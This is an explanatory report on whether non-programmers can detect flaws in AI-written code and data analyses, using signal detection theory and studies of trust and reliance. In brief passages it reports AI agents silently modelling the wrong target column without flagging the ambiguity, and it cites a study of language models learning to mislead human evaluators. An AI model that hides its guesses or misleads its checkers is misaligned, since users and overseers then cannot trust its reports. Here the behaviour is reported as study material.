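# Can non-experts detect flaws in AI-generated code?

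## What does a non-expert see when an AI writes the code?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chat programs such as ChatGPT, can write code from a request in ordinary language. Many products built on them also run the code and return the result. Someone who has never programmed can therefore ask for a sales forecast or a small web application and have it within minutes.

AI systems make mistakes when they write code, and if no programmer reads the code, the person who asked for it has to find them. That person is often a non-expert, meaning someone without professional training in programming or data science, though perhaps with long experience in another field. There is little direct evidence on whether non-experts can tell sound AI-generated work from flawed work, which is a separate question from whether they trust AI too much or too little. Most of it comes from two surveys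 of marketing and sales professionals that Virk and Liu published in August 2025, one with 10 participants and the other with 18. Samples that small can show that a difficulty exists, but not how common it is.

Of 26 respondents (two fewer than the two surveys' participants combined), 18 used tools such as ChatGPT for data analysis daily or weekly. Most of the people tested were therefore judging a kind of output they regularly saw at work. The respondents were not a random sample of their profession, so the figure is not an estimate for marketing and sales as a whole.

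### From question to answer

The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT*, a help page for staff and students, describes the usual sequence. The user uploads a data file, and ChatGPT reads the first several rows to identify each column's name and data type. The user then asks something like "What is the average GPA by major?", and ChatGPT writes a Python program, runs it and returns the result.

According to OpenAI's *Extracting Insights with ChatGPT Data Analysis*, a command such as "analyze" or "compare" is enough, so the user does not have to name a method. But every analysis involves choices about which columns to use, how to handle missing values, which statistical technique to apply and how to measure success. ChatGPT makes any of these choices that the user does not. The choices are recorded in the code, which the user can open with a button that Coursera describes as "View analysis"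 at the end of the response, but this is little help to someone who cannot read Python.

A non-expert is left with the result and whatever explanation of the method the AI gives. Virk and Liu's participants, for example, worked from natural-language explanations of what the AI's code did.

OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* warns that ChatGPT may choose a method that does not match the user's intent on the first try, and asks users to review the generated code, outputs and assumptions before relying on a result. OpenAI also presents the tool as a personal analyst for business users. Many of them can't review the code, but they can review the outputs, as well as any assumptions ChatGPT states in plain language.

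### Non-programmers, beginners and programmers

Studies of AI-generated code have involved three groups of people, and the differences between them matter. Non-programmers cannot read or write code, but they may know the subject of the analysis very well, as Virk and Liu's marketing and sales professionals did. Beginners, mostly students, have taken about one programming course. Programmers write or review code at work.

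Researchers define these groups differently. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who build software by describing what they want to an AI, known as "vibe coding", and sorted them by self-reported experience into three groups of 54. Its "non-developers" have no formal programming training or professional experience, which comes close to the non-programmers described here. Its "novice developers" are a wider group than beginners, since tutorials or small personal projects are enough to qualify. Its "professional developers" include academics who write code for research.

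These groups shouldn't be ranked on a single scale of ability, because checking an analysis takes some knowledge of the subject as well as of code and statistics, and people have these in different proportions. A student who has just finished a first course may be able to follow a short program line by line without knowing when electronics sell, while a sales manager may know the trade's calendar by heart but be unable to read the program. A detection rate measured on students is therefore weak evidence of how well managers would do, and vice versa.

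### A sales prediction, worked through

One of Virk and Liu's examples is about predicting a product's sales from marketing data. They cite an early edition of a guide by LatentView, an analytics company, as the source of their data. A later edition, *A complete guide to Marketing Mix Modeling and use cases* (2024), describes weekly figures for a retailer's product from July to December 2017, including sales, television advertising and discounts.

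A prediction model is a rule that turns such inputs into an expected sales figure. The simplest version, linear regression, adds together a base level of sales, some amount for each unit of advertising, and some amount for each point of discount. The computer "fits" the model by finding the amounts that best match past sales. Nobody knows beforehand which of the many kinds of model will do best on a given product, so analysts commonly try more than one. The AI in the example compared two.

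To compare the models fairly, the analyst needs to test them on data they have not already used. The analyst therefore splits the rows into training data, to fit each model, and test data, to check its predictions. Without the split, a model can look excellent because it has fitted chance variation in particular weeks along with the real pattern, a fault statisticians call overfitting.

How to split the data is not a purely technical choice. Half a year of weekly figures makes about 26 rows, so an analyst who holds back a fifth of them judges the models on five weeks. If those weeks run from late November through December, the training data contain almost nothing of the Christmas season, a problem that someone in retail might notice sooner than a statistician.

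To score the two models, the AI used the mean squared error. For each test row, the computer subtracts the predicted sales from the actual sales, squares the difference, and then averages the squares:

MSE = (1/n) × Σ (actual − predicted)²

Here n is the number of test rows, and Σ is the sum over them. Squaring stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling out and penalises large misses more heavily than small ones. It also produces very large numbers. If a model misses by 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 in three weeks, the squares are 25 million, 100 million and 225 million, and their mean is about 117 million.

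The AI in the example reported a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. A reader can do very little with that figure. If sales are in dollars, it is in squared dollars, and no one has a sense of what a good number of squared dollars would be. Its square root, about 11,573, is in the same units as sales and gives the rough size of a typical miss. (For the three weeks above, the root is about 10,800, somewhat more than the plain average miss of 10,000, because of the extra weight on the largest one.)

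Even the figure of 11,573 is hard to judge without knowing how much the product sells. For a product that sells 20,000 a week, a miss of that size would make the forecast close to useless. For one that sells 500,000 a week, it would be a little over 2 percent. LatentView lists other measures that include a comparison. The mean absolute percentage error is the average miss as a percentage of actual sales. R-squared is the share of the variation in sales that the model accounts for, so a model no better than guessing the average every week scores 0 percent. A sales manager could have used either measure to question the forecast.

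### Flaws in the code and flaws in the method

The same example can go wrong in ways that differ a great deal in what a non-programmer could notice.

An implementation flaw is a mistake in the code itself. A typical example is a call to a function that does not exist, because the model has invented a plausible name. Someone who sees only a description of the method cannot find this mistake. However, the program normally stops with an error message when it reaches the invented name, so a system that runs its own code has a chance to fix the mistake before the user sees anything. Mistakes that do not stop the program can survive this check. For example, the description may say that prediction error is measured on the test data, while the code mixes up two variable names and measures it on the training data. The user cannot find this flaw by reading the description, however carefully, because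 it correctly describes a sound method that the program did not carry out.

An approach flaw is a mistake in the method that would remain even if the code were perfect. One example is reporting 133,936,095 as the only measure of quality, since a flawless program would print the same number. A non-expert can see the evidence and object without knowing Python, but must be willing to say "I cannot tell whether this is good".

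Judged by the purpose of the analysis, "flaw" seems a fair word. A manager who has to order stock needs to know whether either model is accurate enough to act on, and ranking the two models doesn't show that. Some data scientists might dispute the word and say the AI chose a sound method but reported it badly. Mean squared error is a standard measure, and it ranks the models correctly because taking square roots never changes which of two numbers is smaller.

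An omission is an approach flaw in which something is left out. Suppose the user asks why sales peaked in certain weeks, and the AI explains the peaks by advertising and discounts without considering holidays. LatentView's *A Complete guide to Marketing Mix Modeling (MMM)* includes holidays such as Thanksgiving and Christmas among the standard variables of a sales model. Leaving them out can change the conclusion. If a retailer offers its big discounts only in holiday periods, an analysis without holidays will attribute some sales to the discounts that Christmas would have brought anyway, and the manager may then discount more than is worthwhile.

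Readers can see the unreadable error figure on the page, but to notice a missing holiday they have to remember that it should be there. Marketing professionals know about Christmas, so they have the knowledge to catch this flaw. Even so, Virk and Liu found that their participants often missed flaws that took no technical knowledge to recognise.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) similarly classifies the failures of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps), separating a wrong plan from a sound plan with a faulty implementation. It adds a category for mistakes that a domain expert would have avoided, which might well include the missing holidays. When the question is what a non-programmer can detect, however, the missing holidays belong with the approach flaws, because rewriting the code would not remove them.

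### Why code that runs can still be wrong

A program runs without error when the computer can carry out each of its instructions. The computer has no information about what the user meant to ask, so a clean run is weak evidence that the answer fits the question. Still, Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which users took the fact that code ran as a sign that it was correct.

*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent whose task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent combined the lists without specifying which entries belonged together, so the software defaulted to pairing every entry in one list with every entry in the other. The output was a tidy table of 25 rows, in which first place in one ranking stood next to fifth place in the other. No error message appeared. A user who opened the table expecting five rows might have caught the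 mistake, but someone reading a summary based on the table would have been much less likely to notice it.

In other cases the program answers a similar question instead of the one the user asked. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) altered 51 prediction tasks to make it unclear what the agent was supposed to predict. In a bicycle-rental task, they renamed the column of rental counts "val_1", added an equally plausible decoy called "val_2", and changed the request to "predict value". Five AI agents built working models for the wrong column in 39 to 63 percent of the ambiguous tasks, and never flagged the ambiguity in these cases. Choosing at random between two plausible columns would be wrong about half the time, so the percentages do not indicate how often agents misread everyday requests. The lack of warning is more worrying, because a user would have seen nothing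 in the finished work to show that the agent had guessed.

Flaws are somewhat easier for users to notice in software with a visible interface. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI-built shopping page with a box for promotional codes. When a customer enters a valid code, the page displays "Discount applied!". The program calculates the reduced total but neither saves nor displays it, so the customer still sees the old price. This is an implementation flaw, but a person with no knowledge of code can find it by looking at the total. Users can't check the sales forecast this way when they make their decision, because the sales figures that would expose a bad forecast won't exist until next season.

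## How does detecting a flaw differ from calibrating trust?

A sales manager who can't check an AI's forecast until next season still has to order stock now. If about seven in ten of the AI's earlier forecasts proved sound, she can reasonably put 70 percent confidence in the new one. But she can't tell from that record whether this particular forecast is sound.

Knowing how often an AI is wrong is a separate ability from knowing where it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how studies of human decisions with AI measure their results, reports that this research has mainly measured trust. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) instead tests whether people can detect flaws at all.

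### Confidence, reliance and detection

Trust calibration is how closely a person's confidence in an AI matches how often the AI is correct. To test it, a researcher can take all the outputs that the person rated as, for example, 70 percent likely to be correct and count how many were. If about 70 percent were, the person is well calibrated at that level of confidence.

Reliance is a behaviour. People rely appropriately on an AI when they accept its correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones. Accepting an incorrect output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

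Detecting a flaw means judging that a particular output is flawed, whether or not the person acts on that judgement. Researchers can ask people whether an output is flawed or ask them to identify the flaw. Identifying it is harder, because someone can reject a bad analysis for a mistaken reason. The measures described below use people's judgements of whether an output is flawed.

A person can detect flaws, have calibrated trust, or rely on AI appropriately without doing the other two. A manager who puts 70 percent confidence in every analysis is well calibrated if about 70 percent of them are correct, but if she uses them all, she accepts every flawed one. Her colleague notices that a forecast ignores Christmas but relies on it anyway because the order is due that afternoon. He may also be badly calibrated if the flaws he has caught have persuaded him that the AI is nearly always wrong. Another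 manager never uses AI forecasts for large orders. When a forecast is flawed, she has relied on AI appropriately, even though she hasn't read the forecast and doesn't know how accurate the AI is.

Her rule stops working once she also receives sound forecasts, because she rejects those too. When some outputs are sound and others are flawed, nobody can rely appropriately on each one without some way to tell them apart.

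### Two users and 100 analyses

Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure how well people pick out a signal, here a flaw, from background noise. Calling a flawed output flawed is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Calling a sound output flawed is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed outputs called flawed, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound outputs called flawed.

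A hit rate means little by itself, because anyone can reach 100 percent by objecting to everything. A study that shows participants only flawed outputs therefore can't distinguish people who detect flaws from people who tend to object regardless.

Suppose an AI produces 100 analyses, of which 30 are flawed, and two users review them. User A knows that 70 percent are sound but can't tell which, so A gives each analysis a 70 percent chance of being sound and rejects 30 at random. On average, A catches 9 of the 30 flawed analyses and rejects 21 of the 70 sound ones. User B catches 24 of the flawed analyses and rejects 7 sound ones. A rejects 30 in total and B rejects 31, so a researcher who recorded only how often each user accepted the AI's work would see hardly any difference between them.

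Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), shows the difference:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84 percent lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

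To see why z is used, suppose that each output arouses some suspicion in the reader, and that the amount varies across outputs along a bell curve. If the reader has any ability to detect flaws, flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average, so their curve sits further up the scale. The reader objects whenever suspicion passes a cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations, which is also the definition in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019).

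User B calls 10 percent of the sound analyses flawed, so B's cut-off lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average for sound work. B also calls 80 percent of the flawed analyses flawed, so the same cut-off lies 0.84 standard deviations below the average for flawed work. B's d′ is the distance between the two averages, about 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 standard deviations. User A calls 30 percent of both kinds flawed, so A's two averages are the same and A's d′ is 0.

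The criterion, c, describes where the cut-off sits:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The criterion is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive value means the user is reluctant to object, a negative value means the user is ready to object, and zero means neither. User A's criterion is 0.52 and User B's is 0.22, so both lean towards accepting.

These formulas assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which may not hold for real readers. They also fail when a rate is 0 or 100 percent. For example, someone who catches four flaws out of four has a hit rate of 100 percent, for which z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the counts before using the formulas. This happens often in studies that give each participant only a few tasks.

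### Scoring confidence

User A's stated confidence of 70 percent exactly matched the share of outputs that were sound, so A could object that the comparison is unfair. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability estimates, shows what this match achieves. It is also a mean squared error, here between the stated probability that an output is sound and the actual result (1 if sound, 0 if flawed), so lower is better.

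User A misses by 0.3 on each of the 70 sound analyses and by 0.7 on each of the 30 flawed ones. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.49, which average 0.21 over the 100 analyses.

User B rejects 31 analyses, of which 7 (22.6 percent) are sound, and accepts 69, of which 63 (91.3 percent) are sound. If B states exactly these probabilities of soundness for each group, B is also perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.11.

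The score splits into parts that show where the improvement comes from:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the outputs. With 70 percent sound, it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for anyone who judges them. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the share of outputs that turn out sound at that level of confidence. It is zero for both users. Resolution measures how far a person's groups of outputs differ from the overall average of 70 percent. User A has put everything into one group, so A's resolution is zero and the score stays at 0.21. For User B, the resolution is

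0.31 × (0.226 − 0.70)² + 0.69 × (0.913 − 0.70)² ≈ 0.10

and subtracting this from 0.21 gives B's score of about 0.11. The whole of B's advantage comes from telling analyses apart.

Now suppose User B is overconfident, and calls every rejected analysis certainly flawed and every accepted one certainly sound. B is wrong about 13 of the 100, so the Brier score is 0.13, of which calibration error accounts for only about 0.02. This version of B is badly calibrated but scores much better than the perfectly calibrated User A.

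The two abilities also differ in how a person could acquire them. A statistic like "about 70 percent of these analyses are sound" is enough to calibrate User A's trust, but it would not enable A to recognise a bad analysis.

### What a warning changes

Suppose someone now warns User A that the AI often makes mistakes. User A still can't tell good analyses from bad ones, but becomes more suspicious of all of them and rejects 60 percent at random.

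| | Flaws caught (of 30) | Sound analyses rejected (of 70) | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 9 | 21 | 58 | 0 | 0.52 |
| User A, after the warning | 18 | 42 | 46 | 0 | −0.25 |
| User B | 24 | 7 | 87 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

After the warning, User A catches twice as many flaws but also rejects twice as many sound analyses, and makes fewer right decisions overall. The warning has shifted A's criterion from reluctant to ready to object, but A still has no ability to tell flawed analyses from sound ones. In a study that counted only flaws caught, the warning would look like a great success.

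The warning leads A to catch 9 more flaws but also to reject 21 more sound analyses, which is worthwhile only if missing a flaw is more than about 2.3 times as bad as rejecting a sound analysis. In that case, though, A should reject all 100, because further random rejections would catch flaws and discard sound analyses in the same ratio. If missing a flaw is less bad than that, A should accept all 100. A person with no sensitivity therefore never gains by accepting some analyses and rejecting others, whereas User B does across a wide range of relative harms.

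The warning may also worsen User A's calibration. If A gives each analysis a 40 percent chance of being sound when 70 percent are, the calibration error rises from zero to 0.09 and the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30. If only 40 percent of the analyses had been sound, the same warning would have corrected A's overconfidence. In both cases, A would be equally poor at telling which analyses are flawed.

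User A is an extreme case. Real people might respond to a warning by reading more carefully, which could also raise d′. Only experiments with real warnings can show how often people respond this way.

One experiment did find a shift in the criterion alone, although it tested AI recommendations rather than warnings. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 participants sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a certain theme. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, presented alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

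All three groups that received AI recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than the group without AI did, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower. The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity or Brier score, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge did not affect their criterion.

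The signal in this experiment was a theme in a set of words, not a flaw in the AI's work, so the figures don't carry over to code. The lack of a significant difference in d′ also doesn't prove that there was no difference. But the result does make it risky to treat a change in how often people object as evidence that their ability to detect flaws has changed.

### Does appropriate reliance already include detection?

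One could reasonably object to treating detection as a separate subject. Schemmer and colleagues, quoted by Raees and Papangelis, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. By that definition, anyone who relies appropriately has already detected the errors, so researchers could just keep measuring reliance.

The objection is right about the definition, but many studies use measures that don't match it. In 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, the researchers judged reliance by the final decision alone. If the AI was wrong and the person ended up with the right answer, the researchers counted this as appropriate reliance. The person might have spotted the error, or might equally have had the right answer from the start and ignored the AI.

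Another 10 studies used a stricter method that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. The participant answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may change their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes the two resulting measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps their own answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Researchers leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because these show nothing about reliance.

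This method suits a doctor who reads an X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion, but it suits a non-programmer much less. The sales manager has no forecast of her own to keep or abandon, because she asked the AI for one she couldn't make herself. The method also drops cases where an analyst and an AI both fail to account for Christmas and reach the same wrong answer, even though the analyst has failed to detect a flaw.

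Scores for appropriate reliance can also improve for reasons unrelated to detection. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that drew on photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed, which meant that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right.

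Participants who saw the separate assessments followed the advice more often when the two agreed. Their score for appropriate reliance rose, though just short of statistical significance. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not improve. When an AI is right three times in four, people who simply follow it more often will usually be right more often. Likewise, if User A accepted all 100 analyses, right decisions would rise from 58 to 70, but missed flaws would also rise, from 21 to 30.

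Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to separate the two effects. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from the person's own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of the same information. Part of the person's shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, which they call reliance loss. The rest comes from following it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss. They calculate discrimination loss by comparing the person with a second ideal decision-maker, who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did but may choose when.

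The calculation can be simplified for the 100 analyses by counting right decisions. User A accepts 70 analyses. Accepting 70 would produce no mistakes if they were the 70 sound ones, so A has no reliance loss. A makes 58 right decisions, and the 42 wrong ones are all discrimination loss. User B accepts 69, one fewer than ideal, and so loses 1 right decision to reliance. B loses another 12 to discrimination.

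Real data can show the same pattern. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. The participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. Adjusting their general level of trust would have addressed the smaller problem.

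Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. The two losses are not wholly independent, though, and Guo and colleagues expect most attempts to reduce one to affect the other.

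A larger analysis also points to discrimination. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to 10 datasets covering over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's and the AI was right, they adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that people cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice well enough, and that they take too little advice overall.

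Berger and colleagues treat correct advice as the signal, so a "hit" means following good advice. If a flaw is the signal instead, a hit means rejecting wrong advice (80 percent) and a false alarm means rejecting correct advice (66 percent). Sensitivity is the same either way, roughly 0.43 when calculated from these averages. The criterion changes sign, from about +0.63 to −0.63, because a reluctance to take advice is a readiness to reject it. The 80 percent alone overstates how well people detected flaws, because they also rejected two thirds of the good advice.

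The analysis also shows that people can sometimes make better use of AI advice without getting better at judging it. In one dataset, people trying to recognise fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time by themselves, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. They could have done much better by taking more of its advice. In another dataset, people classified book reviews with 88 percent accuracy and the AI with 84 percent. People there were already about as willing to take advice as they should have been, and only getting better at telling good advice from bad could have helped them much.

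A non-programmer who asks an AI for a sales forecast may be closer to the person judging hotel reviews. If the AI is far better at the task than she is, she could do best by trusting it more, even if some flawed forecasts get through. But unlike the participants in that experiment, she can ask the AI to try again, pay an analyst to check the work, or postpone the decision. Doing so every time would cancel most of the benefit of using the AI, so she needs to know when it is worthwhile, and she can't judge that from her general level of trust.

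### Noticing an error without changing one's answer

People can also detect an error without changing how much they rely on the AI. The clearest example comes from an experiment on teaching videos, not code. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on 10 qualities without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its reasons, rated how far they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The instructions said that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its scores instead of copying them.

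The researchers secretly altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. After discarding unsuitable cases, they compared the 26 remaining planted errors with 80 scores that the AI had got about right. Experts counted as objecting to a score if they rated their agreement with it at 2 or lower out of 5. They objected to 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct scores. These rates correspond to a d′, which measures the ability to tell wrong scores from right ones, of about 1.1, and a criterion, which measures reluctance to object, of about 0.7. The experts therefore had real but moderate ability and were rather reluctant to object. They caught larger errors more often, detecting 29 percent of two-point errors and 55 percent of four-point errors.

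Yet the experts seldom revised their own scores. They did so in 17 percent of cases where the AI's scores were correct and 21 percent of cases with planted errors. These rates are so close that it would be hard to tell from the revisions alone that the experts had noticed anything.

Dong and colleagues describe this as recognising a problem without necessarily acting on it, which may make the experts sound more passive than they were. The experts had already scored every video themselves. An expert who had given a video 4 and then saw the AI give it 1 could disagree with the AI and leave the 4 alone, which would be the right response. An expert who paid the AI no attention would also leave the 4 alone, so the agreement ratings are needed to tell the two apart.

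The detection rate probably overstates how well the experts find flaws, because the researchers excluded planted errors that a viewer couldn't verify from the video without outside knowledge. They would have excluded the omission of holidays from a sales analysis.

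## How do experiments make participants sceptical and careful?

A person who accepts a flawed analysis may have trusted the AI too much to check it, may not have cared enough to read closely, or may have searched hard and found nothing. The outcome is the same in each case, so researchers who want to measure people's ability to detect flaws have to make participants expect flaws and give them a reason to search. If participants still miss the flaws, misplaced trust becomes a less likely explanation and inability a more likely one.

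Virk and Liu argue that overconfidence can't explain why the marketing and sales professionals in their study missed so much, because they had warned the participants about mistakes, asked them to find some, and offered them money for doing it well. The strength of this argument depends on whether those measures made the participants sceptical and careful.

### What Virk and Liu did

The 10 participants in the first survey each assessed eight analyses. Every task included a highlighted note that the AI's methods or results "often have mistakes" and that some might be hard to notice. Telling participants something beforehand to change how they approach a task is called priming. Participants first restated the AI's method in their own words, then listed any shortcomings, including steps the AI had left out. The top three performers received a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay. The second survey,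 with 18 participants, mostly followed the same procedure.

Virk and Liu did not report how reliable participants believed the AI to be, though probably few thought it was faultless after eight such notes and eight requests for shortcomings. In several cases, participants wrote that they were satisfied with an analysis. They may have ignored the note, or searched suspiciously and found nothing. No group did the tasks without the note, the bonus and the restatement, so nobody knows whether these measures changed the number of flaws found.

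The $6 bonus was worth less than it looks. If all ten participants had an equal chance of winning, it was worth 0.3 × $6 = $1.80 each on average, or about 22 cents per analysis. Extra effort earned even less, because a participant who did nothing special already had some chance of winning. Someone who raised their chance from 30 to 50 percent by working harder gained $1.20 on average.

Virk and Liu also don't explain how they scored performance or whether they penalised invalid criticisms. If they didn't, the best way to win was to list every complaint that came to mind. Every analysis had at least one flaw, so there are no false alarms from which to calculate participants' sensitivity (d′, how well they separate flawed from sound work). Without a penalty, though, the misses are somewhat stronger evidence that participants didn't notice the flaws, since they had an incentive to object.

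Restating a method forces people to read it, but they can restate it without understanding much. A participant can write that the AI "compared two models using mean squared error" without knowing what mean squared error is. In the second survey, participants' restatements often mirrored the AI's outline.

No experiment seems to have directly tested restatement for this purpose. The closest evidence is an earlier experiment, described in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), that tried to force people to think, for example by delaying the AI's explanation. People followed fewer wrong predictions, but also fewer correct ones. That looks more like a change in criterion (c, how much evidence a person needs before objecting) than a gain in sensitivity.

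### Do warnings help people tell good advice from bad?

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of warnings, though it did not involve code. The study recruited 400 people online. Each answered two logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from OpenAI's model GPT-4o, and answered again. The study paid them $1.28, plus up to $0.26 for accurate answers. The LSAT advice was right half the time.

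One group of about 100 saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted the words the model had been least certain of when writing. The last group saw the argument without its answer, or the calculation without its final step, and had to work out what the AI was recommending.

All three changes reduced over-reliance in at least some analyses, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people often rejected more good advice too. The table shows how the changes differed in the LSAT results. It leaves out cases where a participant's first answer already matched the advice, and its last two columns can be calculated from the two rejection rates.

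| LSAT advice | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With a reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| With the answer left out | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting mainly changed people's criterion for accepting advice. They rejected much more of the wrong advice, but also much more of the right advice. The plain reminder did better. It significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which compares how often people follow right and wrong advice. But this result could easily be chance, because it was the only one of 12 such comparisons across the two tasks to pass the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.04).

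The reminder's effect on the jar estimates is another reason for doubt. If following the AI means moving more than halfway towards its number, the reminder raised rejection of bad advice from 39 to 47 percent and of good advice from 20 to 26 percent. Sensitivity stayed at about 0.56, while the criterion fell from 0.56 to 0.36. Sensitivity rose somewhat under looser and stricter definitions of following, but none of these improvements in appropriate reliance was statistically significant.

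Participants' confidence was also a poor guide. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI's advice than after they had made the right choice. They answered 36 percent of the questions correctly alone and 46 percent with advice. They would have reached 62 percent if they had always picked the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) provides better evidence of a gain in sensitivity, from an experiment on text that a language model had partly made up. Participants who received a warning rated the fabricated text as less accurate but did not lower their ratings of genuine text. General suspicion would have lowered both. Even with the warning, they detected only about 32 percent of minor fabrications and 57 percent of major ones.

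These results make it plausible that Virk and Liu's note had an effect, but they don't show what the effect was. A suspicious reader may recognise a false statement in a text from general knowledge, but suspicion is less useful for judging a statistical method if the reader doesn't know which method should have been used. Repetition may also have weakened the note. Virk and Liu's participants saw it eight times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people can learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

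### How to pay for a verdict

A researcher can also reward each judgement separately instead of giving a prize to the best performers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judge whether AI-written programs were correct. The students knew Python, had ten minutes per program, and could run it on their own test cases. Their pay depended on both their verdicts and how confident they said they were in them.

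| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Average pay at a 50% chance of being right | Average pay at a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Let p be the chance that the verdict is right. Claiming certainty earns 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p dollars on average. Claiming 75 percent earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p. Certainty pays better when

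1 + 8p > 2 + 2p, which means p > 1/6.

Claiming to be certain is also better than answering "unsure" whenever p is above one-eighth. So it is the best choice for anyone who thinks their verdict is more than one-sixth likely to be right. A student choosing between two verdicts can always pick one they think is at least 50 percent likely to be right. A student who has no idea should therefore pick a verdict at random and claim to be certain.

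Students who wanted the highest average pay had no reason to report their real confidence, and those who disliked risk might have chosen 75 percent to avoid ending up with $1. Their stated confidence reflects both their beliefs and their attitude to risk, so it can't be used to measure calibration. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the payments are not a "proper scoring rule", a scheme under which people earn most on average by stating their true confidence, and that they deliberately discouraged "unsure".

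A proper scoring rule with the same extremes could pay $9 minus $8 times the squared error of the stated confidence. A right verdict at 75 percent would earn $8.50, a wrong one would earn $4.50, and "unsure" would earn $7 either way. A student who is really 75 percent confident would average $7.50 by reporting that, and $7 by reporting either certainty or complete doubt. But the student could also collect $7 for every program by answering "unsure" without reading any of them, so it is understandable that Wen and colleagues wanted a different rule.

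Their scheme encourages correct verdicts much more strongly than a prize for the top three does. A student who works hard enough to raise p from 50 to 75 percent gains $2 on a single program, which is more than the average value of Virk and Liu's bonus for all eight analyses. Wrongly rejecting a program also costs as much as wrongly approving one, so the payments don't favour objecting. However, the students were programmers in training, so their results don't show how the scheme would affect people who can't read code.

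### Does money improve detection?

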